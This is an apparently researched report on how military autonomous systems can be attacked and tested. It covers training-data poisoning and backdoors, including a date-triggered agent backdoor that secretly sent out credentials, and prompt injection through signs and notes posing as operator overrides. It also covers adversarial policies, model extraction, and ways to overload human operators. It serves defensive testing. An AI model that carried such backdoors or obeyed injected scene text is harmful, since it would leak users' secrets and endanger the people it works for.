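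Some computer security researchers share this view. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that academic attacks may fail in real conditions, and that an enemy who has broken into the network will find ordinary cyberattacks on the AI more practical. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) makes a stronger claim in its title, and treats the design of the wider system and its processes as a defence in its own right.

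The sceptics are probably right about hiding a moving vehicle from a high-flying aircraft, but their evidence is much weaker for machines that work close to the ground. A supply vehicle senses its surroundings from a few metres to a few tens of metres away, and at those distances stickers, umbrellas and thermal clothing have all had some success. The commercial drone case shows that an attacker can sometimes succeed without inside knowledge, and the umbrellas came from an ordinary online printing service. Evasion is also harder to detect than jamming. The enemy can locate a jammer by its signal and shoot at it, but a vehicle that has misread a sign reports nothing unusual.

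DARPA's reply is more cautious. Bastian points out that the operational risks are still unknown, because most demonstrations took place in laboratories, with full access to the data and the model. The threat is therefore unproven, but nobody has shown that it is small either. The RAND study doesn't fill this gap, because it covered only attempts to hide objects and left decoys for later work. Yet creating a false obstacle may be easier than hiding a real one from a vehicle that remembers what it has seen.

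## Attacks on training data, models and suppliers

An enemy can attack a model long before anyone installs it in a vehicle. Developers collect data, label and store it, train a model (usually starting from one that someone else trained), package the result with other software, and send out updates after fielding. An attacker can interfere at any of these steps. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data used to train, validate or test the model, often to plant a backdoor. An attacker can also change the finished model, or the software that loads it, without touching the data.

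### Collection, labelling and storage

An enemy can poison training data without access to the developers' computers by changing what their cameras record. Suppose an enemy knows that drones are filming its roads and that developers will use the footage to train a model to recognise vehicles. It covers the civilian lorries on those roads with red tarpaulins. The labellers correctly mark each lorry as civilian, and the model may learn to treat a red tarpaulin as a sign of a civilian vehicle. If the enemy then puts red tarpaulins on its missile launchers, the model may classify them as civilian too.

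This example is hypothetical, but models do learn such shortcuts by accident. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, mention models that always associate cows with grass. Their report concludes a research programme on backdoors at IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. They call these weaknesses "natural trojans", and an attacker who finds one may be able to use it like a planted backdoor.

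Everyday objects seem to be less reliable backdoor triggers than artificial patterns. The same report describes a competition that used an image classifier with 16 planted backdoors. Patches such as a smiley face worked in 92 to 98 percent of cases, while forks, apples and other ordinary objects worked in 18 to 43 percent.

An attacker with access to the image database can add records or change labels. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) took a set of US traffic sign images and added copies of stop signs with a small yellow square on them, labelled as speed limits. The model they trained on this data misclassified 90.3 percent of stop signs bearing the square as speed limit signs. They also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and the model classified a single photograph of it as a speed limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

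Some large public datasets are spread over many web servers, and developers download the pieces when they need them. If the owner of one server lets its domain name expire, an attacker can buy the name and serve different images from the same address. Developers who download from that address then get images that nobody has checked, even if the dataset's curators checked the originals carefully.

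### Poison with correct labels

A careful labeller would notice a stop sign labelled "speed limit". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker instead changes the images and leaves every label correct. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with photographs of dogs and fish.

The attacker starts with a target image t, such as a particular fish that the model should mistake for a dog, and a base image b, an ordinary picture of a dog. Let f(x) be the network's features for an image x, meaning the list of numbers it calculates just before its final decision. The attacker then searches for the image x that minimises:

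‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term pulls the features of the new image towards those of the fish. The second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog, and β (beta) sets the balance between the two. A person labels the image a dog, but the features the network computes for it are almost identical to those of the fish. Training shifts the network's boundary between the two categories so that the poisoned image falls on the dog side. The fish is right next to it, so it usually ends up on the same side. The attacker doesn't have to alter the fish picture, so there is no trigger to find.

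Shafahi and colleagues took an existing network and retrained only its last layer, on 1,800 ordinary images and one poisoned one. They repeated this 1,099 times with a different target image each time, and the attack always succeeded. Accuracy on other images fell from 99.5 percent by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The conditions favored the attacker, because the attacker knew the network and the last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training images. When the researchers retrained every layer, the network could learn to tell the poison from the target, and attacks using about 50 poisoned images succeeded at most 60 percent of the time.

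Later work removed some of these restrictions. Zhu (2019) designed poisoned images for networks that the attacker had never seen, in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, and *MetaPoison* (2020) extended the attack to networks trained from scratch. But each of these attacks targets one specific image. They seriously threaten a face recognition gate with a fixed camera, and probably threaten a moving vehicle less, because an enemy can rarely predict the exact picture the vehicle's camera will take.

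### How much poison an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) found that, at least for the models tested, an attack needs about the same number of poisoned samples whatever the size of the training dataset. Researchers had mostly stated the amount of poison as a share of the training data, which made very large datasets look safe. The UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute conducted the study jointly.

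Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

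The pattern was similar for fine-tuning, in which an existing model is trained further on a smaller dataset. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

The study concerned language models, not military perception, so it does not show that 250 doctored photographs would backdoor a vehicle's vision system. The behaviour it tested, producing gibberish, is also very simple. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty was always getting documents into the training data, not writing enough of them. Even so, the result is a reason to avoid requirements that set a tolerable percentage of unverified data. A limit of 0.1 percent would permit 1,000 unverified records in a dataset of a million.

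*SilentCall* (2026) reports similar experiments on AI agents, in which the number of poisoned examples again determined whether the backdoor took hold. But when poisoned examples outnumbered ordinary ones, the agent misbehaved even without the trigger, which would reveal the attack.

The trigger in that study was the date. In 2026 the agent secretly sent out login credentials, while its answers to the user stayed the same. A vehicle with this type of backdoor would pass every trial that finished before the chosen date.

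### Why a backdoored model passes the test

Developers usually judge a model on a held-out test set, which is a collection of examples that they keep out of training. Here is how a backdoored model passes such a test, with notional numbers:

1. The testers set aside 10,000 clean road images. The attacker's trigger is an orange triangle on a barricade, and none of the 10,000 images contains one.
2. A model trained on clean data labels 9,500 of the images correctly, an accuracy of 95 percent.
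3. The backdoored model has learned the same task from nearly the same data, plus a rule that applies only when the triangle is present. It labels 9,490 images correctly, or 94.9 percent.
4. The testers see a difference of 0.1 percentage points. With 10,000 images, chance alone typically moves the result by about 0.2 points, so they have no reason to be suspicious.
5. The enemy puts a triangle on a real barricade, and the model reports a clear road in 95 images out of 100.

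In general, if q is the share of test images that contain the trigger, C the accuracy on images without it, and T the accuracy on images with it, then:

measured accuracy = (1 − q) × C + q × T

When q is zero, T disappears from the equation, so the test result is the same however badly the model behaves with the trigger. In this example, C is 94.9 percent and T is 5 percent, so the testers would need the triangle in about 111 of their 10,000 images to lower the measured accuracy by one percentage point.

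Real results are similar. The backdoored traffic sign model of Gu and colleagues was right on 89.3 percent of clean images, compared with 90.0 percent for a model without a backdoor. A version with a flower as the trigger scored 90.2 percent.

The problem is worse if the testers draw their images at random from the poisoned dataset. If that dataset has 100,000 images, 200 of them poisoned, a random tenth will contain about 20 poisoned images, each with the attacker's label. When the backdoored model gives the attacker's answer on these images, the scoring software counts it as correct, so the backdoor raises the score. Independent test data prevents this mistake, but it won't reveal the backdoor unless it includes the trigger.

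### Pretrained models, updates and software

Most developers of vision models download a pretrained model and retrain part of it for their own task, so they also inherit whatever its makers put in. Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor would survive retraining by taking their backdoored model for US signs and retraining it on clean images of Swedish signs. On ordinary Swedish signs, the retrained model was right 74.9 percent of the time, better than the 72.7 percent of a comparison model that never had a backdoor. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6 percent, against 70.2 percent for the comparison model.

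The retraining had therefore weakened the backdoor without removing it. The researchers then strengthened the neurons that responded to the trigger before passing the model on. This cut accuracy on signs with the trigger to 45.1 percent, but it also cut accuracy on ordinary signs to 68.3 percent, which an attentive buyer might notice.

An attacker who can reach the model file can edit the parameters directly instead of poisoning the training data. An attacker can also hide a backdoor in the network's architecture, for example in the mathematical function that connects two layers. Retraining normally changes the parameters but not the architecture, so it may not remove this kind of backdoor. If the attacker controls the update system, a single altered file could reach every vehicle in the fleet.

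Insiders already have the access that these attacks require. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance sabotaged a model's training by changing its code. They also describe how researchers from the security company Wiz broke into shared AI platforms at SAP and Hugging Face, where an intruder could have begun altering other customers' models.

Attacks on the surrounding software are better documented than hidden triggers. An attacker can upload a tampered model under a name one letter different from a trusted one and wait for a developer to mistype the trusted name. Attackers have also uploaded model files containing malicious code to public repositories. The code runs as soon as a program loads the file. These are conventional software attacks, and conventional security measures can stop many of them.

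When the IARPA researchers ran their hidden-trigger detectors on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attacks, and they say that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers in the wild. This is a reasonable argument for spending the money on ordinary software security instead, but the evidence is fairly weak because the detectors have serious blind spots and an enemy who had backdoored a military model would have good reason to save the trigger for a war.

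### Extraction and captured vehicles

Extraction means learning a model's workings or its training data by querying or observing the model. The simplest goal is to copy the model. The linear model from the previous section has 10,000 weighted inputs. An attacker who can see its exact score sends a blank image, then sends the same image with one input raised by 1. The change in the score is the weight on that input. Repeating this for every input reveals the entire model in 10,001 queries. A deep network is much harder to solve this way, so attackers usually collect its answers to many inputs and train a copy on them.

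*Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines model inversion as using access to a trained model to reconstruct training examples or infer sensitive characteristics. One method starts with a blank image and adjusts the pixels until the model is highly confident that it shows a particular person or object. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) includes a recognisable face that researchers recovered from a model in this way.

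Model inversion often gives only crude results. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), inverting a deep network may produce only a typical example that bears little resemblance to the real data. That might be enough for an intelligence service, since a rough outline of a launcher would show which launcher the model was trained to detect.

Membership inference is a narrower attack that tries to determine whether a particular example was in the training data. Models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on, and the attacker looks for that extra confidence. An enemy that suspected some of its photographs had leaked could use this attack to check whether the model was trained on them.

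Designers can make extraction harder by limiting queries and hiding the model's confidence scores. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024) explains that inversion generally relies on those scores or on the model's internal features. Another defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single example has much influence on the model. The noise can also make the model less accurate. In an early study of a model that set drug doses, enough noise to prevent inversion would have put some patients at risk.

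An enemy that captures a vehicle can copy its model, read the model's internal features and run it with no limit on queries, unless the designers have protected the model with encryption that survives capture. Evasion attacks also become easier to design, because the enemy no longer has to work from a substitute model.

If the whole fleet runs the same model, losing one vehicle exposes all of them. Retraining the model and updating the other vehicles may achieve very little. In the RAND experiment from the previous section, an attacker with the training data and the architecture did almost as well without the parameters as with them. A captured model might therefore be nearly as useful for attacking its successor as for attacking the original, if the two share training data and architecture.

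### Provenance records, signatures and bills of materials

A provenance record lists where each piece of data or software came from, who handled it and what they changed. A digital signature lets a recipient check that a file is identical to the one a named party signed. Together they defeat several of the attacks above. A replacement image from an expired domain won't match the signed original, and neither will a model file altered on its way to the vehicle.

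Signatures and provenance records don't help if the data or model was poisoned before anyone signed it. The footage of lorries under red tarpaulins is authentic, so its provenance record would be accurate. A supplier can also sign a backdoored model in good faith, and an insider may hold a valid signing key.

An AI bill of materials is an inventory of everything that went into a model. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, proposes one with seven parts:

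- a description of the model and its known weaknesses
- a description of the training and test data
- a record of how the training was done
- a list of pretrained components and their origins
- a list of the software it depends on
- the results of adversarial security tests
- the government's legal rights to each component

Courtney, a US Navy engineering officer, wants this inventory to travel with a model whenever one military service passes it to another. It would be most useful after a problem is discovered. If a popular pretrained model turned out to have a backdoor, for example, officials could quickly find every system that contained the model. Until a problem is found, the inventory gives testers a list of places to look, but no assurance that any of them is clean. It is also limited to what the suppliers themselves know, which may be no more than "images from the web". According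 to Courtney, a congressional statement accompanying the 2026 defence authorisation act says policies on software bills of materials should also apply to AI "where feasible", which could allow many exceptions.

### Scanning for backdoors

A scanner tries to find a backdoor in a finished model without access to the training data. Weight analysis, one of the two main approaches, looks for statistical oddities in the parameters. It often has to be trained on a large collection of clean and backdoored models. One team in the IARPA programme used 288 traffic sign classifiers, half of them backdoored. A programme office that has bought a single proprietary detector has no such collection.

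Trigger inversion searches for the trigger itself. For each possible answer, the scanner looks for a small pattern that makes the model give that answer on many clean images. If a tiny pattern works for "clear road" but every other answer needs a much larger one, the model is suspect. The search takes a lot of computing power, and it assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, so it could miss a trigger made of an unusual combination of ordinary objects.

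The IARPA programme measured detectors by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a detector will give a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The best trigger inversion results varied widely between types of model:

| Models tested | AUC |
|---|---|
| Object detectors, 2022 | 0.96 |
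| Object detectors, 2023 | 0.93 |
| Classifiers of network traffic, 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models, 2024 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models was achieved only on backdoors that worked more than 95 percent of the time. When the evaluators tried the four leading detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst result was close to guessing. Scores for detectors of backdoors in question-answering models fell much less when the backdoors were weaker, in most cases by less than 0.05. Weak backdoors still matter to a military tester because an enemy may get several chances to use them. A trigger that works 30 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts.

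Microsoft has since built a scanner that detects backdoors in language models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That is a good result, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms in a test of 13 about 5 percent of the time.

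False alarms matter because backdoors are presumably rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88 percent of backdoors but wrongly flags 5 percent of clean models. For every 1,000 models, it would raise about 50 false alarms and find at most one backdoor. Some of those alarms would come from natural trojans, which testers should still investigate because an enemy can exploit accidental weaknesses too.

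A scanner may also identify a backdoor's trigger only approximately. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that listed phrases very close to a model's secret trigger, none of which set off the backdoor. Testers would know roughly where to look, but a supplier could fairly object that they had not demonstrated any fault.

### Trusted retraining

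The most thorough remedy is to replace the suspect model with one trained from scratch, on data whose history the government knows and on computers it controls. This removes any tampering with the old parameters. But it is expensive, and if the training data is poisoned, the new model will learn the same backdoor.

Further training on clean data is cheaper but less dependable. Gu and colleagues' backdoor partly survived it. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened one of their backdoors, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. A team therefore can't assume that a fixed amount of retraining will be enough.

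Specialised repair methods do better on the problems they were built for. In an IARPA test on traffic sign classifiers, removing suspicious connections reduced the success rate of attacks to 24 percent, but it also reduced clean models' accuracy on ordinary images to 51 percent. A second method, which corrected the network's internal signals as it ran, cut the success rate to 7 percent and kept clean models' accuracy at 98 percent. However, its developers trained it on classifiers with patch triggers, and it may do worse against less familiar attacks. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal unsolved, because defenders can't be certain that a repaired model is clean.

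## Attacks on decision-making, machine teams and human operators

A vehicle with clean training data and accurate cameras and radar can still do what an enemy wants. The enemy may manoeuvre in a way that the vehicle's software handles badly, put up a sign that the software obeys, send false reports to the other machines in its team, or wear out the person who supervises it.

### Opponents that exploit a learned policy

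A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action. In reinforcement learning, a program develops its policy by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. It gets little practice in situations that rarely come up during training. An opponent who finds such a situation can steer the program into it with ordinary, legal moves. Researchers call the opponent's strategy an adversarial policy.

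*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example, an attack on KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. The adversary won more than 97 percent of games after training with less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounding the ring, rather than by playing Go well. KataGo misjudges the danger until it is too late. Human experts learned the method and used it, unaided, to beat KataGo.

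The adversary trained by repeatedly playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. While choosing a move, it could query KataGo's network to predict the reply, but it had no access to the network's parameters. An enemy who had captured a vehicle, or built an accurate simulator of one, could train an attack in much the same way.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) then tested three defences. The first trained KataGo on examples of the ring attack, after which it never lost to the original adversary. But when the researchers trained that adversary further, with 8 percent of the computing power used for the defence, its win rate rose from 0 to 92 percent. In the second, an attacker and a defender took turns improving over nine rounds. The final defender nearly always beat the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the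 defender's computing power, won 81 percent of games against it. The third used a neural network of a different design, which was vulnerable to the same type of attack.

The defender did better with more computation per move. The last attacker from the nine rounds won up to 90 percent of games, but only 42 percent when the defender ran 65,536 search steps before each move. A drone that has to choose an action fifty times a second doesn't have time for that many steps.

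Go is unusually favorable to a defender because each player has a limited set of legal moves, both can see the whole board, and KataGo was a very strong player. But a real enemy will rarely get unlimited practice against an exact copy of its target. The 97 percent success rate against KataGo therefore can't be used to estimate how often an attack on a drone would succeed. As in Go, though, a military system's good record against known attacks is probably weak evidence of how it would handle new ones.

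*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simple way to measure how exploitable a policy is. Testers freeze the policy, train an exploiter against it until the exploiter stops improving, and report how often the exploiter succeeds. The result is only a lower bound on the policy's exploitability, because a better exploiter might succeed more often. In three of the nine Go rounds, the defender looked tougher than it was, and Tseng and colleagues think this was because the attackers had got stuck during training. Testers would need to train several exploiters from different starting points, and should report how much computing power they used.

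### Drones that chase and dodge

Learned policies for drones have similar gaps. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026) trained a net-carrying interceptor together with a drone that tries to escape it. In 10,000 simulated runs in a large arena, the interceptor caught the agile drone 66.5 percent of the time, but it caught a drone hovering in place only 20.7 percent of the time. A crude program that flies straight at its target caught the hovering drone in every run.

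The likely reason is that the escaping drone was always moving during training, so the interceptor had rarely encountered a stationary one. An enemy who knew this could escape by hovering. Nobody had searched for this weakness, and a deliberate search might find worse ones. The weakness also depended heavily on the setting. A version of the interceptor trained in a smaller arena caught the hovering drone there 90.7 percent of the time.

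The crude program crashed in 73.5 percent of runs when it chased the agile drone in the large arena, because it took no account of the arena's boundaries. The agile drone had not been rewarded for causing crashes. Hand-written rules can be as exploitable as learned ones, so a test of decision-making should also cover components that don't use machine learning.

Safety rules are a particularly useful target. Gavin and colleagues found that the escaping drone could quickly learn to stay near the walls, where the interceptor avoided following, and they had to add a penalty to stop it. *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) reports that a simulated fighter learned to exploit the rule that kept its opponent from flying too low. Designers have good reasons for such limits, including the ones that trigger a backup controller in runtime assurance. But an enemy can try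 to exploit any limit it can predict, so some test opponents should know where the limits are.

Training against a wider range of opponents makes a policy harder to exploit. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared drones trained against many past opponents with drones trained against only the latest one. Each method's score was the lower of its win rates as pursuer and as evader, so skill in one role couldn't hide weakness in the other. The best version scored 0.59, compared with 0.27 for training against the latest opponent alone.

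Even so, this version did worse than expected at catching hovering drones. The training program chose opponents partly by difficulty, but gave hovering, circling and figure-of-eight flight a single score. Good results against moving targets therefore hid poor results against hovering ones, and the drone got too little practice against hovering targets. When the researchers scored hovering separately, the problem went away.

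A test report can hide a weakness in the same way. If a drone defeats 19 types of opponent 95 percent of the time and a twentieth type only 20 percent of the time, its average success rate is still 91 percent, but the enemy will use the twentieth type.

The hardware evidence is encouraging but limited. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues flew two real 40-gram drones against each other 42 times. Their best pursuer caught a hovering drone in all five attempts, but an evader trained by a related method in only two of five. Cameras around the room gave each drone the other's exact position. A military interceptor has to determine its target's position itself, so a field test would have to vary the quality of tracking as well as the opponent's tactics.

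Searches for failures also work on other machines. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for sequences of small disturbances that would defeat the controllers of four-legged robots. Even state-of-the-art controllers failed badly. The team validated the method in simulation and on a real robot. For road vehicles, *AED* (2025) trains two or three hostile cars in simulation to cause collisions, and uses a language model to propose different kinds of accident for the search to cover.

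### Instructions hidden in the scene

Some newer robots use a language model as a planner. The model receives a camera image and an order in plain language and writes a plan, which conventional software carries out. The model cannot reliably distinguish the operator's order from other text it processes. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in that other text. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) lists several ways such instructions can reach a robot: visible text, transcribed speech, web pages, the robot's stored memory and messages from another machine. The Pentagon's manual for operational and live fire testing excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, so it offers little help with testing these planners.

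For *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched for the wording and colours that made a sign most effective. In one simulation, a drone had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof until the researchers put a sign reading "Safe to land" on the debris-covered one. They also tested a real robotic vehicle, blocking its path with another vehicle that carried a printed sign telling it to proceed. The model wrote in its reasoning that going forward could cause a collision, but it ordered the vehicle forward because of the sign.

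Wording mattered more than colour. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked in simulated driving tests, so people nearby might not realise what a sign was for. A similar attack fooled an aerial search system that was looking for a particular police car. When researchers digitally added the police department's name to a black civilian sports car, the system identified the car as its target. An enemy could try the same thing with a military vehicle's markings, which would be far cheaper than designing camouflage.

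These attackers knew the task and the designers' standing instructions to the model. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tried simpler, unoptimised notes on a robot that sorts fruit and vegetables into baskets. Generic labels such as "Common drop zone" never worked. Notes worded as an operator override, system update or safety protocol worked between 57 and 80 percent of the time on two of the three models, depending on how the researchers phrased their order to the robot.

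Giving the robot a more explicit order made it more vulnerable. Notes that rewrote the sorting rule had failed completely against simpler orders, but they began to work when the order spelled out the rule. In 99.9 percent of successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so the models weren't overlooking the conflict. The most resistant model, Qwen3-VL-32B, seems to have been safer mainly because it attended less to text in the scene, so a larger or more conspicuous note might defeat it.

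Blanking out all text before the image reached the model stopped every attack. But a military vehicle may need to read a road sign or a minefield warning, so a test should include both signs the vehicle should obey and signs it should ignore. The test should also vary each sign's language, position and claimed authority. The models in this experiment have successors, so the exact rates are already dated.

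It is also better to score a system on its actions than on its plans, because a bad plan may not be carried out. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes ten missions in which a language model sends commands to a real autopilot and is scored on evidence of what the aircraft did, not on what the model wrote. One mission includes an order that claims to cancel the safety instructions and tells the drone to cut its motors and erase its logs.

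### Robots without a separate planner

A vision-language-action model turns images and an order directly into movements, with no written plan in between. An attacker can design a printed patch that changes those movements. This resembles visual evasion, but the aim is to disrupt an action rather than change a label. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) demonstrates the attack on a real robot arm. When the researchers put the patch in view, the arm moved to a position they had chosen and stayed there. It resumed its work when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back.

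An attacker may not need access to the robot's own model. Developers often train a public model further for their task. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) showed that patches designed on the public version can still work on the modified one. Some of these patches make the model behave as if there were a second robot in the picture.

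Their defence uses the sensors in the arm's joints, which a patch can't affect. The software calculates from the joint angles where the arm should appear in the image, and compares that with where the model's visual features place it. If the two positions differ, it looks for the part of the image causing the mismatch and blocks it. The researchers also designed attacks to evade this check, which did less damage. The method needs a camera that can see the robot's own body, so it would suit a bomb-disposal arm better than a drone with a forward-facing camera.

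The experiments differ in how much of the system was real. In this table, "failure" means the robot did what the attacker wanted or did not complete its task.

| Experiment | What was real | Failures without attack | Failures under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burbano and colleagues, sign on unsafe roof | Nothing; simulated flight | 0% | 92% |
| Burbano and colleagues, sign on blocking vehicle | Photographs from a robot's camera | 4% (GPT-4o), 17% (InternVL) | 88%, 54% |
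| Samarakoon and colleagues, paper notes | Photographs of a workspace; no robot moved | 0% | 27% (GPT-4o), 29% (Gemini 2.5 Flash), 5% (Qwen3-VL-32B) |
| *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), two tasks | Complete robot arm, 50 trials per condition | 28%, 42% | 88%, 92% |

The experiment on a complete robot arm is the strongest evidence in the table, because the attack had to work through the camera, the model and the motors. The test conditions were still very different from those on a battlefield. The 18-centimetre patch stood facing an overhead camera, and the attacker had partial access to the model and a short recording of the robot at work. A camera on a moving vehicle might capture such a patch only briefly and at an angle.

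Testers also need a harmless patch for comparison. In the simulated tests in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, the robot failed 86 percent of the time with an adversarial patch from an attacker who had no access to the model, 39.5 percent with an ordinary patch, and 23.5 percent with no patch. Testers should also vary the number of cameras. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that an adversarial object lowered success by 14 to 19 percent when one camera could see it, and by 31 to 40 percent when three could.

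### Warnings that stop a robot

An enemy could halt a convoy by shouting "stop". In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) inserted short safety warnings into the audio transcripts of simulated household robots. A real attacker could play such warnings through a cheap loudspeaker. When the robots stopped, they were doing what people want a robot to do when somebody shouts a warning.

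Giving several different warnings worked better than repeating one. With the most effective phrases, a robot running InternVL3.5 stopped 38 percent of the time after one warning, 29 percent after the same warning repeated three times, and 79 percent after three different warnings. The researchers think the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of the same emergency. Warnings that a camera could check, such as one about a liquid spill, were less effective than a claim that the motor was overheating.

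The obvious defence, telling the model not to trust what it hears, reduced the average stopping rate across four models from 68 to 12 percent, but all four then responded to fewer than 7 percent of genuine hazards. One model, Qwen3-VL, rarely stopped but kept pausing to acknowledge the warnings, so the attack disrupted it in 98 percent of cases. That figure overstates the attack's effect, because the model wasted about two-thirds of its turns this way even without an attack.

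A test that counted only complete stops would have missed the pauses, and a robot that ignores real hazards would have passed a test that included none. Because the results come from generated images and typed transcripts, with no microphone, engine noise or wind, they are better evidence about the trade-off between security and safety than about how often a loudspeaker would stop a military vehicle.

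### Teams of machines

Machines in a team act on each other's messages. Encryption and digital signatures make it hard for an outsider to forge a message, but a captured drone may still hold valid keys, and the others will accept its false reports as genuine.

One compromised member can have a large effect on a team. Suppose ten drones agree on a target's position by replacing their estimates, in each round, with the average of all ten. The compromised drone instead keeps sending the same false position. Each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the honest drones' estimate and the false one, so after 22 rounds their estimate has moved 90 percent of the way. At ten rounds a second, that takes just over two seconds.

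If the drones used the median instead of the average, a single false report would have little effect. But any rule fails if enough members are compromised. A classic result in computer science shows that, when messages carry no signatures, a group can guarantee agreement only if fewer than a third of its members are compromised. Ten drones could therefore tolerate three compromised members. These figures come from calculation rather than experiment, and a real swarm would also lose messages and have members that make errors without being compromised. A test should vary how many members the red team controls and where they sit in the network, and measure how long the others take to detect and exclude them.

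An enemy can also exploit a team's coordination rules. If drones must keep a minimum distance from other aircraft, a hostile drone can break up their formation by flying into it, without sending any message. If the drones divide tasks by bidding, a compromised drone can make the best bid for every task and then do none of them.

Language models add another route of attack, because text that redirects one robot can also affect others in its team. In simulations, *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) found that the same text, aimed at the same model, succeeded 50 percent of the time on one task and 90 percent on another. Testing on a single task would therefore give a poor estimate of the risk.

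Task scores can be misleading. In the study, the attack made a robot break an egg it was supposed to slice, yet its average task score rose from 0.63 to 0.90. This happened because the simulator still let the robot slice the broken egg, and the attack had made the robot focus on the egg earlier than usual. With a real egg, the score could not have exceeded 0.75. Testers of military teams should record irreversible losses, such as ammunition fired or a vehicle driven into a river, separately from the task score.

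Machine teams can fail without any attack. *Lessons in Learning* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a fictional case in which two attack drones from different manufacturers approach the same vehicle. One identifies it as an enemy tank and the other as a friendly personnel carrier, both with high confidence, and jamming prevents a human from deciding. Each drone might have passed its own tests. An enemy could cause the same deadlock by fooling only the weaker drone.

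CNAS wants standards for how autonomous systems behave around each other, and shared simulation tools to test them. The number of combinations is a serious obstacle. Ten types of machine form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, even without counting changes in terrain or software. Testers will probably have to start with the combinations that commanders plan to use.

### The human operator

The Defense Science Board counts any method of making an autonomous system less effective as counter-autonomy. This includes causing operators to lose trust in the system, encouraging them to trust it too much, and overloading them.

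An enemy can overload an operator with little effort. Suppose an operator supervises eight vehicles, each of which requests help twice an hour. If each request takes three minutes, the operator is busy for 48 minutes of every hour. If an enemy then stages one extra obstacle per vehicle every two hours, the operator has no free time left, and any further delay leaves vehicles waiting. Every vehicle still meets its specification, and a test with one operator and one vehicle wouldn't reveal the problem. Testers should therefore vary the number of vehicles and the rate of requests, and measure how long each request waits.

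Steinberg and Gal warn that false alarms can have a "cry-wolf" effect, in which operators gradually learn to ignore a robot that keeps calling for help unnecessarily. This is a reasonable prediction, but they did not test it on people. If it is right, an enemy could trigger many false alarms, then attack once the operator had stopped checking.

Distrust can also do more harm than the attack that caused it. If an enemy spoils three deliveries out of a hundred and the commander responds by putting drivers back in every vehicle, the enemy has stopped all hundred from being made autonomously. Whether the commander is right depends on whether the attacks will continue. Testing can help the commander decide by showing which conditions are still safe.

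Misplaced trust in automated systems has led to deaths even without an enemy attack. In 2003, US Patriot air defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three crew members. A later official review found that the system worked largely automatically and that operators had learned in training to trust its software. An enemy who could make such a system misidentify an aircraft would benefit from that trust.

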